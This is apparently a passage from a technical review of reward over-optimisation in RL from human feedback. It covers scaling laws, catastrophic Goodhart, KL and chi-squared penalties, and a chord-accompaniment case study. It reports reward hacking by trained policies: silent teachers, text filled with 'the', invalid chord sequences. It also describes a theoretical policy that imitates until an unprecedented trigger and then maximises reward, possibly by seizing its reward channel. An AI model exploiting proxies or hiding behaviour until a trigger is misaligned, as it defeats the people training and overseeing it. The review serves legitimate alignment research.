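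This counts against a suggestion that Gao and colleagues made on weak evidence, that two reward models with equal loss on held-out data would resist optimisation equally well. A judge's accuracy on ordinary stories does not show how it will rate the unusual ones that a policy discovers. Raychev and colleagues did confirm that larger judges help, even when they are larger than the policy. Their comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain, because the two kinds were also trained differently. The gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share errors with the judges that performed better. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

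Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, they prove that the average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

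σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate limits. For any positive number t, a policy with divergence K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the t that minimises this bound gives σ√(2K). This accounts for the square-root rise at the start of the curves. The other limit comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and nothing is known about the rest. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so even perfect use of the comparisons cannot yield more than that.

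The divergence a designer allows should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. With ten times as many comparisons, the designer can allow about 2.3 more nats. If all the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the greatest possible gain by about 10%. Divergence beyond the limit cannot bring more gold reward, and it gives the model more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

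Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward, and held when they added noise to the labels. They optimised with best-of-n and by directly reweighting the reference model's probabilities, not with PPO. Divergence from the reference model grows much faster under PPO, so a developer cannot use Aouad and colleagues' budget in nats as a limit for a PPO run.

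Developers can also correct the proxy instead of restricting the policy. They can train several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the scores disagree. An answer that only one model overrates then receives a low reward. Medina and Janet did something similar with molecules by giving less weight to uncertain predictions. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which such ensembles and other pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. They also cite a proof that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward estimate can succeed where one trained on the plain estimate fails, if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough. Comparing the models' scores does not reveal an error that all the models share. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models favoured longer summaries more than people did, and several models trained on the same comparisons could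 easily pick up the same bias.

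## Two proofs that a small KL divergence does not guarantee good behaviour

Two papers from 2024 prove that a policy can behave badly even when its KL divergence from the reference model is small. The experiments of Gao and colleagues had suggested that errors in the proxy reward can do little harm if the policy stays within a few nats of that model. One paper shows that if the proxy makes rare but enormous errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence. The other shows that the reference model may give some probability to behaviour that the people it imitates would never show, and that a policy can then make this behaviour common with only a modest increase in KL divergence.

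### How rare errors escape the penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Their result depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how fast the probability of a value above t shrinks as t grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that for every a > 0

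e^(at) P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

Other distributions are light-tailed. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed, and so are financial returns.

Suppose that under the reference model, outputs with a proxy reward above t have probability 1/t². A policy can raise their total probability to 10/t and scale everything else down slightly. Each boosted output is worth at least t, so the change adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward. (It actually adds nearly 20, because the average reward above t is 2t.) The KL divergence is at most

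(10/t) log( (10/t) / (1/t²) ) = (10/t) log(10t)

With t = 1,000, the policy gives a high-scoring output one time in 100, and the KL divergence is about 0.09 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it does so one time in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.00016 nats. The gain is about 10 in both cases, but the KL penalty is close to zero in the second. The same method works for a gain of any size, so no positive limit on KL divergence bounds the proxy reward.

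Light tails make the same shift far more expensive:

| Threshold t | Power-law tail, 1/t² | Exponential tail, e^(−t) | Standard normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 nats | 9.8 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.09 nats | 9.95 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00016 nats | 10 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models. The reward model scores only the finished text, so a policy can multiply the probability of every text scoring above t by the same factor. They show that some set of next-token probabilities produces exactly the resulting distribution over texts.

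Increasing β does not help if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. The closed-form expression for the optimum of the penalised objective divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs. With such a reward, Z is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence also keeps its average close to the reference model's, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. By "catastrophic" they mean that optimisation brings no benefit, not that it causes a disaster. But if a few outputs can do enormous harm, the same argument applies to the lower tail of the true reward, and a tiny divergence no longer limits the average harm.

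Such a policy would be hard to recognise from its behaviour because it nearly always acts like the reference model. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an informal post about the proof, objected that the policy could hardly learn to produce these outputs without developers noticing their extreme rewards. The post's authors accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". They still worried that future training methods might let a model find high-reward actions without first trying them where people can see.

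### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without bound as β falls towards zero. Independence matters because the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). The policy then favours high V as much as it would if there were no error. If V is normal with mean zero and variance s², its average under the optimal policy is s²/β.

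The theorem assumes that an optimum exists for every β, which excludes some light-tailed distributions. With an exponential tail, raising the reward by 10 increases the KL divergence by about 10 nats, and raising it by 100 increases the divergence by about 100. When β is below 1, the reward therefore grows faster than the penalty, and the objective again has no maximum.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall under strong optimisation, though it should keep rising if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true reward, V. In their example, V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every value of V, but only outputs with V between −1 and 1 have any error. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range with large positive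 errors, so the average V of the selected outputs cannot rise much above 1, however strict the selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true reward among outputs with a proxy score above a high threshold m is approximately

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

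With c = 0, this is the rule for independent noise that Gao and colleagues used. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the true reward keeps rising in what they call the benign case, where it varies more than the error does (a > b), although its correlation with the proxy fades among the highest scores.

The formula can be negative when the error varies more than the true reward, so light tails alone do not prevent over-optimisation. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true reward falls by 0.25 points for every extra point of proxy reward.

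Heavy-tailed errors can also make optimisation harmful rather than just useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi then construct an example of the strong form in which the error depends on the true reward. The true reward is never negative and averages 1, and the heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest. If errors above t have probability 1/t², outputs with a proxy score above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.0001.

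In this example, a lighter tail lowers the average true reward of outputs with high proxy scores. If the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, outputs with a proxy score above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.000001. Measuring the tail of a reward model's errors is therefore not enough to predict the effect of optimisation, which also depends on which outputs have the large errors.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

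Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove it, because in unusual cases two heavy-tailed quantities can add up to a light-tailed one.

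Random sampling hardly ever reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best had a score of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1,339.70 under the Llama model. If a policy produced it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama, the divergence would be

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

and the average reward would rise by only

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026

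The second sum implies that Llama's average reward was −0.3329. (The paper prints a minus sign between the two numbers, which would give 0.019.) With a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, best-of-n sampling could instead pick the best of about 1.7 million answers. The string therefore gained very little reward for such a large divergence, the opposite of what catastrophic Goodhart requires. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so a better exploit may exist.

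To see the effect in training, Kwa and colleagues deliberately built a heavy-tailed proxy reward. It added the score from an ordinary reward model, which they treated as the true reward, to an error term that grew steeply with the number of times the word "the" appeared. They used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on this proxy, and a controller adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. The policy at first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the". Later its text was mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The test shows that an adaptive penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation of a heavy-tailed reward, but not that developers are likely to encounter such a reward by accident.

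The theorem proves only that pathological policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the divergence and the proxy reward would both grow, in which case the true reward could grow too. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target. In those setups, the true reward is limited, but more extreme errors can still raise the proxy reward, so the policy may maximise the proxy by giving up some true reward to make those errors larger.

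A bounded reward prevents the problem. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of K nats can change the average reward by at most √(K/2), which is 0.1 for K = 0.02. Developers can clip an unbounded reward to a fixed range, as researchers often do with scores in Atari games. Clipping has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter, because it can give a trading program, for example, the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

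As another solution, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting how many times more likely the policy can make any action. In the worked example, the policy multiplies the probability of high-scoring outputs by 10,000 at t = 1,000 and by 10 million at t = 1,000,000, so a limit of 100 would rule out both. Best-of-n sampling has a built-in limit of n.

But a high limit gives little protection. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with invented distributions for the true reward V and the error X. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising up to n = 65,536. In five of six cases with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at an n of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably above its starting value.

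### When the reference model only imitates a trusted agent

The √(K/2) limit also applies to a bounded true reward, so a policy that stays close enough to a well-behaved reference model can do little harm on average. But the reference model developers actually have is an imperfect predictor of what people would write, and it is not known to behave well.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) begin *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* with a case where a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1%. The forward KL from the person to the model is only about 0.01 nats, so by this measure the model imitates the person very well. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would. Small KL divergences from the person to the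 model and from the policy to the model therefore do not guarantee a small divergence from the policy to the person.

Cohen and colleagues argue that more training data would not remove all such errors, even in an ideal learner. They consider a Bayesian predictor, which keeps many hypotheses about the person, gives more weight to those that have predicted well, and averages their predictions. In their version, Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight.

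Take any program that has predicted the person well so far, and add an instruction to it: once event E happens, act so as to obtain nearly the maximum reward. If E has never happened, the old and new programs have made exactly the same predictions, so the data cannot favour one over the other. If the instruction takes Δ extra bits, the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the old one's weight, both before training and after it. When E first happens, the predictor must therefore give at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to reward-maximising behaviour. A policy that switches to this behaviour has a KL divergence of at most

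log(2^Δ) = Δ log 2 ≈ 0.69 Δ nats

Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the target reward level, plus a small constant. If Δ is 100 bits, the switch adds at most about 69 nats to the KL divergence. That would be a lot for a single short answer, but it covers everything the agent does afterwards. Over a million actions, it averages less than 0.0001 nats per action.

The agent can also wait, imitating the reference model without adding any KL divergence until something simple but unprecedented happens, then using its whole KL budget to change its behaviour. More data removes only events that have already occurred from the possible triggers. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL limit therefore rises extremely slowly as the data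 accumulate. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proof shows that the switch adds little KL divergence, but it does not show that the switch is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a nearly maximal score on an imperfect goal is often dangerous, for example if a capable agent can get it by seizing control of its own reward. They acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic because no computer can run it exactly. They argue that it is still relevant because neural networks seem to share its preference for simple patterns, and because a problem that remains even with ideal prediction deserves attention as real predictors improve.

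### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a real model by setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model for the teacher, which they trained with PPO. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

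At first they used a fixed penalty per token, but could not find a suitable coefficient. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the teacher learned nothing. They then designed a network that could not exceed a given KL budget over the whole conversation, and trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it earned much less reward than the others.

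With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After those turns, the reference model assigned a higher probability to silence, so further empty replies added very little to the KL divergence. The teachers with 10 nats followed the same strategy with moderate success.

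With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can do in every conversation something that the reference model does in only about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from the human data than from the reference model, as their argument predicts. They did not check the data, so this is a plausible guess.

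When they doubled the conversation's length without changing the budget, silence was about as frequent as before with a 10-nat budget and more frequent with a 20-nat one. The divergence per token had halved, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. When GPT-3.5-turbo was asked to compare transcripts, it preferred the original model's to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85%.

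The experiment supports the claim that a policy can steer a predictive model into a simple pattern and keep it there with only a small KL divergence. It does not test the claim that nearly optimal behaviour needs only a small KL divergence because a short program can describe it, because silence is simple whatever the reward. The policy also did not have to wait for an unprecedented event.

### A reference model that asks for help

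Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The reference model would keep only its most plausible hypotheses and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, instead of averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses. If one of the plausible hypotheses implies that the person would never take an action, that action gets a probability of zero.

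These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. Suppose there are only two possible actions, and three hypotheses give the first action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the second 0.7, 0.8 and 1. The minimums are 0 and 0.7, which leaves a probability of 0.3 that the model asks a person what to do.

If the set contains the correct hypothesis, the cautious model never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. The policy's KL divergence from the cautious model is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The guarantee requires the correct hypothesis to be among those considered at the start. The designers can choose the probability that the guarantee holds, but raising it means keeping more hypotheses in the set and asking for help more often.

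Requests for help become rarer over time, but the guarantee is loose. An earlier proof by Cohen and others shows only that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time steps. A probability that falls as 1/√t would satisfy this condition and still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build such a model at a practical scale. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. They also accept that a policy kept close to human behaviour may never perform as well as a machine could.

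### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

Another line of work keeps the ordinary reference model but replaces the KL divergence. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, while the χ² (chi-squared) divergence grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π||π_ref) = E_{y ~ π}[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1

If the policy makes an output 1,000 times more likely, each sample of that output adds about 6.9 to the KL divergence and 1,000 to the χ² divergence.

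*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this divergence to prove a lower bound on the true reward. The proof assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r in the situations that the reference policy encounters. It also assumes that the trained policy never enters any other situation, where the two rewards may differ by any amount.

The bound takes a few lines to derive. Scale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. When training shifts the policy, the proxy gain is the same combination of the true gain and the change in the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that change cannot exceed √χ². Rearranging gives

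true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √(1 − r²) √χ² ) / r

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee an improvement, because the bound is then −0.125. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound therefore proves an improvement only when it is positive. To calculate it, a designer has to know r, which usually requires some knowledge of the true reward.

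The χ² divergence blocks the heavy-tailed exploit described earlier. Raising a probability of 1/t² to 10/t gives a χ² of about (10/t)²/(1/t²) = 100, however large t is, so moving the exploit further into the tail no longer reduces the divergence. This protection requires the proxy to have finite variance. If the tail shrinks only as 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite and the χ² falls as 100/√t, so the bound does not apply.

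Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise divergence between occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the two policies encounter over time, whereas RLHF compares only the probabilities of actions. In a long task, small differences in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a similar bound. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

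Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly for a complex task, so their method, ORPO, trains a discriminator to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The exponential of the discriminator's log-odds estimates the ratio used to calculate the χ² divergence. ORPO thus keeps the policy close to a reference policy instead of to real data.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better.

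| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
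| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference policy. The occupancy penalty did best where consequences build up over time, particularly in glucose control. In RLHF, the χ² penalty beat KL by only 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The χ² runs varied less. The researchers chose each penalty coefficient by the true reward it produced, which a designer with only a proxy could not do.

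Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that ORPO's discriminator received only a few updates in each round of training, so its estimates were poor, and in some environments the policy still entered states that the reference policy never visited. A correlation under the reference policy gives no information about the true reward in those states, so the mathematical guarantee depends on the discriminator's accuracy. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits.

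Liu and colleagues also derive a stronger bound by considering every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and taking the worst one for the policy:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

The last term counts only the part of the policy's shift that did not raise the proxy. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Policies trained on this objective had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's, as expected since they were trained for the worst case, and roughly comparable true rewards. The correlation r is still a problem. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the environment.

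For language models trained directly on human comparisons, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes χPO, a small change to DPO that replaces log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). This adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The paper proves that the trained policy's shortfall relative to any comparison policy π* depends mainly on √C times the statistical error, where C is the average of π*/π_ref over the outputs of π*.

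C measures how well the reference model covers the comparison policy π*. If π* always gives an answer that the reference model gives one time in 1,000, C is 1,000. Matching π* to a given accuracy then takes roughly 1,000 times as many comparisons as matching the reference model. The guarantee assumes bounded rewards, comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a network able to represent the solution. It protects against errors from too few comparisons, but not against a bias that all the labellers share.

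Neither χ² method solves the problem of an imperfect reference model. The penalty for switching to reward-maximising behaviour does become far larger. If the instruction takes 100 bits, the KL limit is 69 nats, while the corresponding χ² limit is about 10^30. But the penalty remains small for behaviour to which the reference model wrongly gives a probability of 1%. Making that behaviour ten times as common adds about 0.14 nats of KL divergence or 0.82 of χ², and leaving it at 1% adds nothing to either.

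## Live musical accompaniment: a discriminator reward added to a KL penalty

Wu and colleagues used a KL penalty and a discriminator reward to train a system that plays chords along with a musician's live melody. Without the discriminator, the reward-trained policy repeated a few safe chords. With it, the chords were almost as varied as those in real songs and fitted the melody at least as well. They conclude that the KL penalty was not enough to prevent this repetition, but they tested only a very weak penalty.

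### Accompanying a melody before hearing it

Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, built the accompanist that this system extends. ReaLchords divides time into sixteenth notes. At each step it starts a chord, holds the last one or stays silent, knowing only the melody x and the chords y up to that point:

π(y|x) = Π_t π(y_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), y_1, …, y_(t−1))

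The policy therefore has to predict the note that its chord will accompany. A transformer trained on songs by maximum likelihood does this badly. If its first few chords clash with the melody, it continues its own progression regardless of the melody.

During reward training, the policy accompanies melodies from the dataset, and two kinds of frozen network score the result. One kind turns the melody and the chords into vectors and rewards a small angle between them. The other estimates the probability that the melody and chords belong to the same song. Both were trained on real pairs and on mismatched pairs, in which the chords came from a different song. The second kind resembles a discriminator, but none of its negative examples come from the policy, so it was never trained to reject a dull loop of two chords that suits almost any melody.

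The objective also includes the KL penalty from Sequence Tutor. The reference model is unusual because it is given the whole melody, including the notes still to come. Penalising chords to which this model assigns low probability trains the policy to anticipate the coming notes.

Such a reference also encourages the policy to play safe chords, which are acceptable however the melody continues but may never be the best choice. For a single choice of chord, the policy that minimises the average reverse KL plays each chord in proportion to the geometric mean of the reference model's probabilities across the possible continuations. Suppose the melody has two equally likely continuations. For one, the reference model plays G 80% of the time, C 19% and F 1%. For the other, it plays F 80% of the time, C 19% and G 1%. The geometric means are 0.19 for C and about 0.09 for each of G and F, so this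 policy plays C just over half the time, although the reference model plays it only 19% of the time.

The 2024 results fit this calculation. The entropy of chord lengths, a measure of rhythmic variety, was 2.19 nats in real songs and 2.21 for the supervised model. It was 1.80 for a policy trained only on the KL term and some rule penalties, and 1.35 for the full ReaLchords system. The researchers noticed a tendency towards "safer" progressions. When they used the whole-melody model as a reward model instead of a KL reference, the policy repeated a single chord.

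### A discriminator that hears only the chords

Wu and colleagues call their method Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT). It maximises the sum of three rewards with equal weight:

R(x, y) = R_coherence(x, y) + R_rules(x, y) + R_adv(y), with R_adv(y) = −log(1 − D(y))

The coherence reward averages the scores of several frozen networks like those in ReaLchords. The rules subtract points for invalid sequences, long silences, stopping early and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. PPO trains the policy on this sum, together with the KL penalty and a small entropy bonus.

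The discriminator D compares the policy's chords with chords from the dataset and receives no melody. An accompaniment that ignores the melody can therefore satisfy D, although it earns little coherence reward. The coherence reward also favours safe loops, which look unlike real accompaniment. When the researchers also gave D the melody, the policy's diversity score fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and its harmony score from 0.497 to 0.467. They suspect that this version of D memorised particular pairs of melody and chords.

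The coherence reward is an average of bounded scores, so it is less likely to outweigh the adversarial reward, which can subtract at most about 0.69 per sample.

### When to update the discriminator

Recognising artificial chords is usually easier than producing convincing ones, so the discriminator tends to improve faster than the policy. The policy learns only from differences in reward, and when the discriminator is confident that every sequence is artificial, those differences almost disappear. For example, if it gives two chord sequences D = 0.001 and D = 0.003, the odds that the second is real are three times as high, but the rewards are also about 0.001 and 0.003. That gap of 0.002 is small compared with the variation in the coherence reward. If a less certain discriminator gives 0.25 and 0.5, the odds again differ by a factor of three, but the rewards are 0.29 and 0.69.

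Wu and colleagues therefore limit how often they update the discriminator. For the first 200 policy updates, they update it once every five policy updates. After that, they update it only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0.

The optimal discriminator's formula helps to interpret this threshold. Against an optimal discriminator, the policy's average adversarial reward is

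E_{y ~ π}[ −log(1 − D*(y)) ] = log 2 − KL(π||m)

where m is an equal mixture of the data distribution and the policy, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, derive for the same reward. The average cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, which a policy reaches when it matches the data exactly. Apart from sampling noise, an average above 1.0 therefore means that the discriminator has fallen behind.

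In the main run, the discriminator received 40 updates during the warm-up and only 27 during the remaining 800 policy updates. It can still adapt to exploits, unlike the permanently frozen discriminator that Chi and colleagues' policy exploited. An exploit raises the adversarial reward, and once the average passes 1.0, the discriminator trains on samples that contain the exploit.

Other teams balance the two networks differently. Damani and colleagues, who work with language models, update the discriminator only when it classifies less than 80% of the latest batch correctly. They draw half of its generated examples from recent outputs and half at random from all earlier ones. Chi and colleagues warm up each network for one epoch, then update both for the rest of training. When they skipped the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly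 below the 49.2 from ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

### Harmony and variety

Wu and colleagues trained on about 23,000 pop and folk songs and tested the policies on songs they had set aside, as well as on Wikifonia, a collection they had not used for training the chord policies. They measured harmony as the share of time in which the melody's note belongs to the chord. For diversity they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of outputs contains. It starts from a matrix of similarities between the N outputs, divided by N. If the eigenvalues of this matrix are λ_i, the score is

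exp( −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i )

If all the outputs are identical the score is 1, and if they have nothing in common it is N.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, retrained | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| PPO without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
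| PPO with discriminator (GAPT) | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO without discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |
| Real data | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test songs, reward training without the discriminator lowered the policy's diversity by 8.7 points, and adding the discriminator restored 5.8 of them. The effect was larger with GRPO, where the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6, so it does not depend on PPO. More diversity is not always better, since the supervised model was more diverse than the real data on both collections but fit the melody poorly.

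The gain in diversity also remained when PPO training was repeated with three random seeds. Diversity averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) with the discriminator and 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without it. The gain in harmony is less certain, because it was 0.020 on the test songs and the discriminator runs had a standard deviation of 0.017.

Some of the extra harmony may also come from bigger chords, since a chord with more notes is more likely to contain whatever the melody plays. GAPT's chords had 3.18 different notes on average, about 6% more than the 3.00 without the discriminator, while harmony was only about 4% higher. Wu and colleagues consider the chord sizes close enough to rule out padding as a way of raising harmony, and real chords are larger still, at 3.28. But the safest conclusion is that the discriminator restored variety without measurably reducing harmony.

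One weakness of the diversity score is that its similarities come from the chord encoder of one of the reward networks, so it shares a component with the reward that the policy was maximising. The musicians who listened provide a more independent check.

### Twelve musicians

Wu and colleagues recruited 12 experienced musicians to play with the supervised model, the retrained ReaLchords and GAPT, without telling them which was which. The team adapted the live interface from *ReaLJam* (2025), which had connected ReaLchords to human players. The musicians played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and then improvised while paying attention to the upcoming chords. After playing with each system, they rated on a five-point scale how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted, and how much control they felt they had.

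GAPT had the highest average on all three questions. The researchers report that it was significantly better than ReaLchords on speed of adaptation and sense of control (p < 0.05). They do not report a significant advantage in matching the melody, or over the supervised model on any question, and they do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

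In these sessions, harmony was similar across the models, at 0.448 for the supervised model, 0.462 for ReaLchords and 0.467 for GAPT. Diversity was 12.5, 9.8 and 11.8, respectively. The musicians' preference for GAPT over ReaLchords therefore fits the difference in diversity better than the small difference in harmony.

The study did not include GAPT without its discriminator. GAPT also had an entropy bonus and two training collections that ReaLchords lacked, and either could have influenced the ratings. In the simulations, however, a policy with both but no discriminator was no more varied than ReaLchords, so the discriminator is the most likely source of the variety the musicians heard.

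In another test, a second model improvised the melody and adapted to the chords. GAPT again beat the version without a discriminator, with harmony of 0.648 against 0.540 and diversity of 12.9 against 5.7. But the supervised model did best on both measures, at 0.650 and 18.1. Wu and colleagues explain that recovering from mistakes is less necessary when the melody model is trained to accommodate its accompanist.

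### More weight and fewer rules

Doubling the weight of the adversarial reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and did not increase diversity, which fell from 26.6 to 26.3. The policy's diversity was already close to that of real songs, and the discriminator doesn't receive the melody, so it rewards plausible progressions whether or not they fit. Doubling the coherence reward changed almost nothing. Doubling the rule penalties lowered harmony to 0.475 and diversity to 25.7.

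Removing all the rule penalties led to reward hacking, even with the discriminator and the KL penalty still in place. The policy produced invalid sequences that broke the required pattern of a chord's start followed by its continuation, and neither harmony nor diversity could be measured meaningfully. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences brought harmony to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1.

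An ideal discriminator would easily recognise sequences that never occur in the data. The discriminator reward did not prevent them, possibly because its penalty is capped, so even certain detection lowers the policy's reward by only 0.69 compared with matching the data. The discriminator may also have failed to detect them, and the published results do not distinguish the two explanations. The KL penalty was certainly too weak, since it subtracts only about 0.01 points for a token that the reference model produces one time in 100,000.

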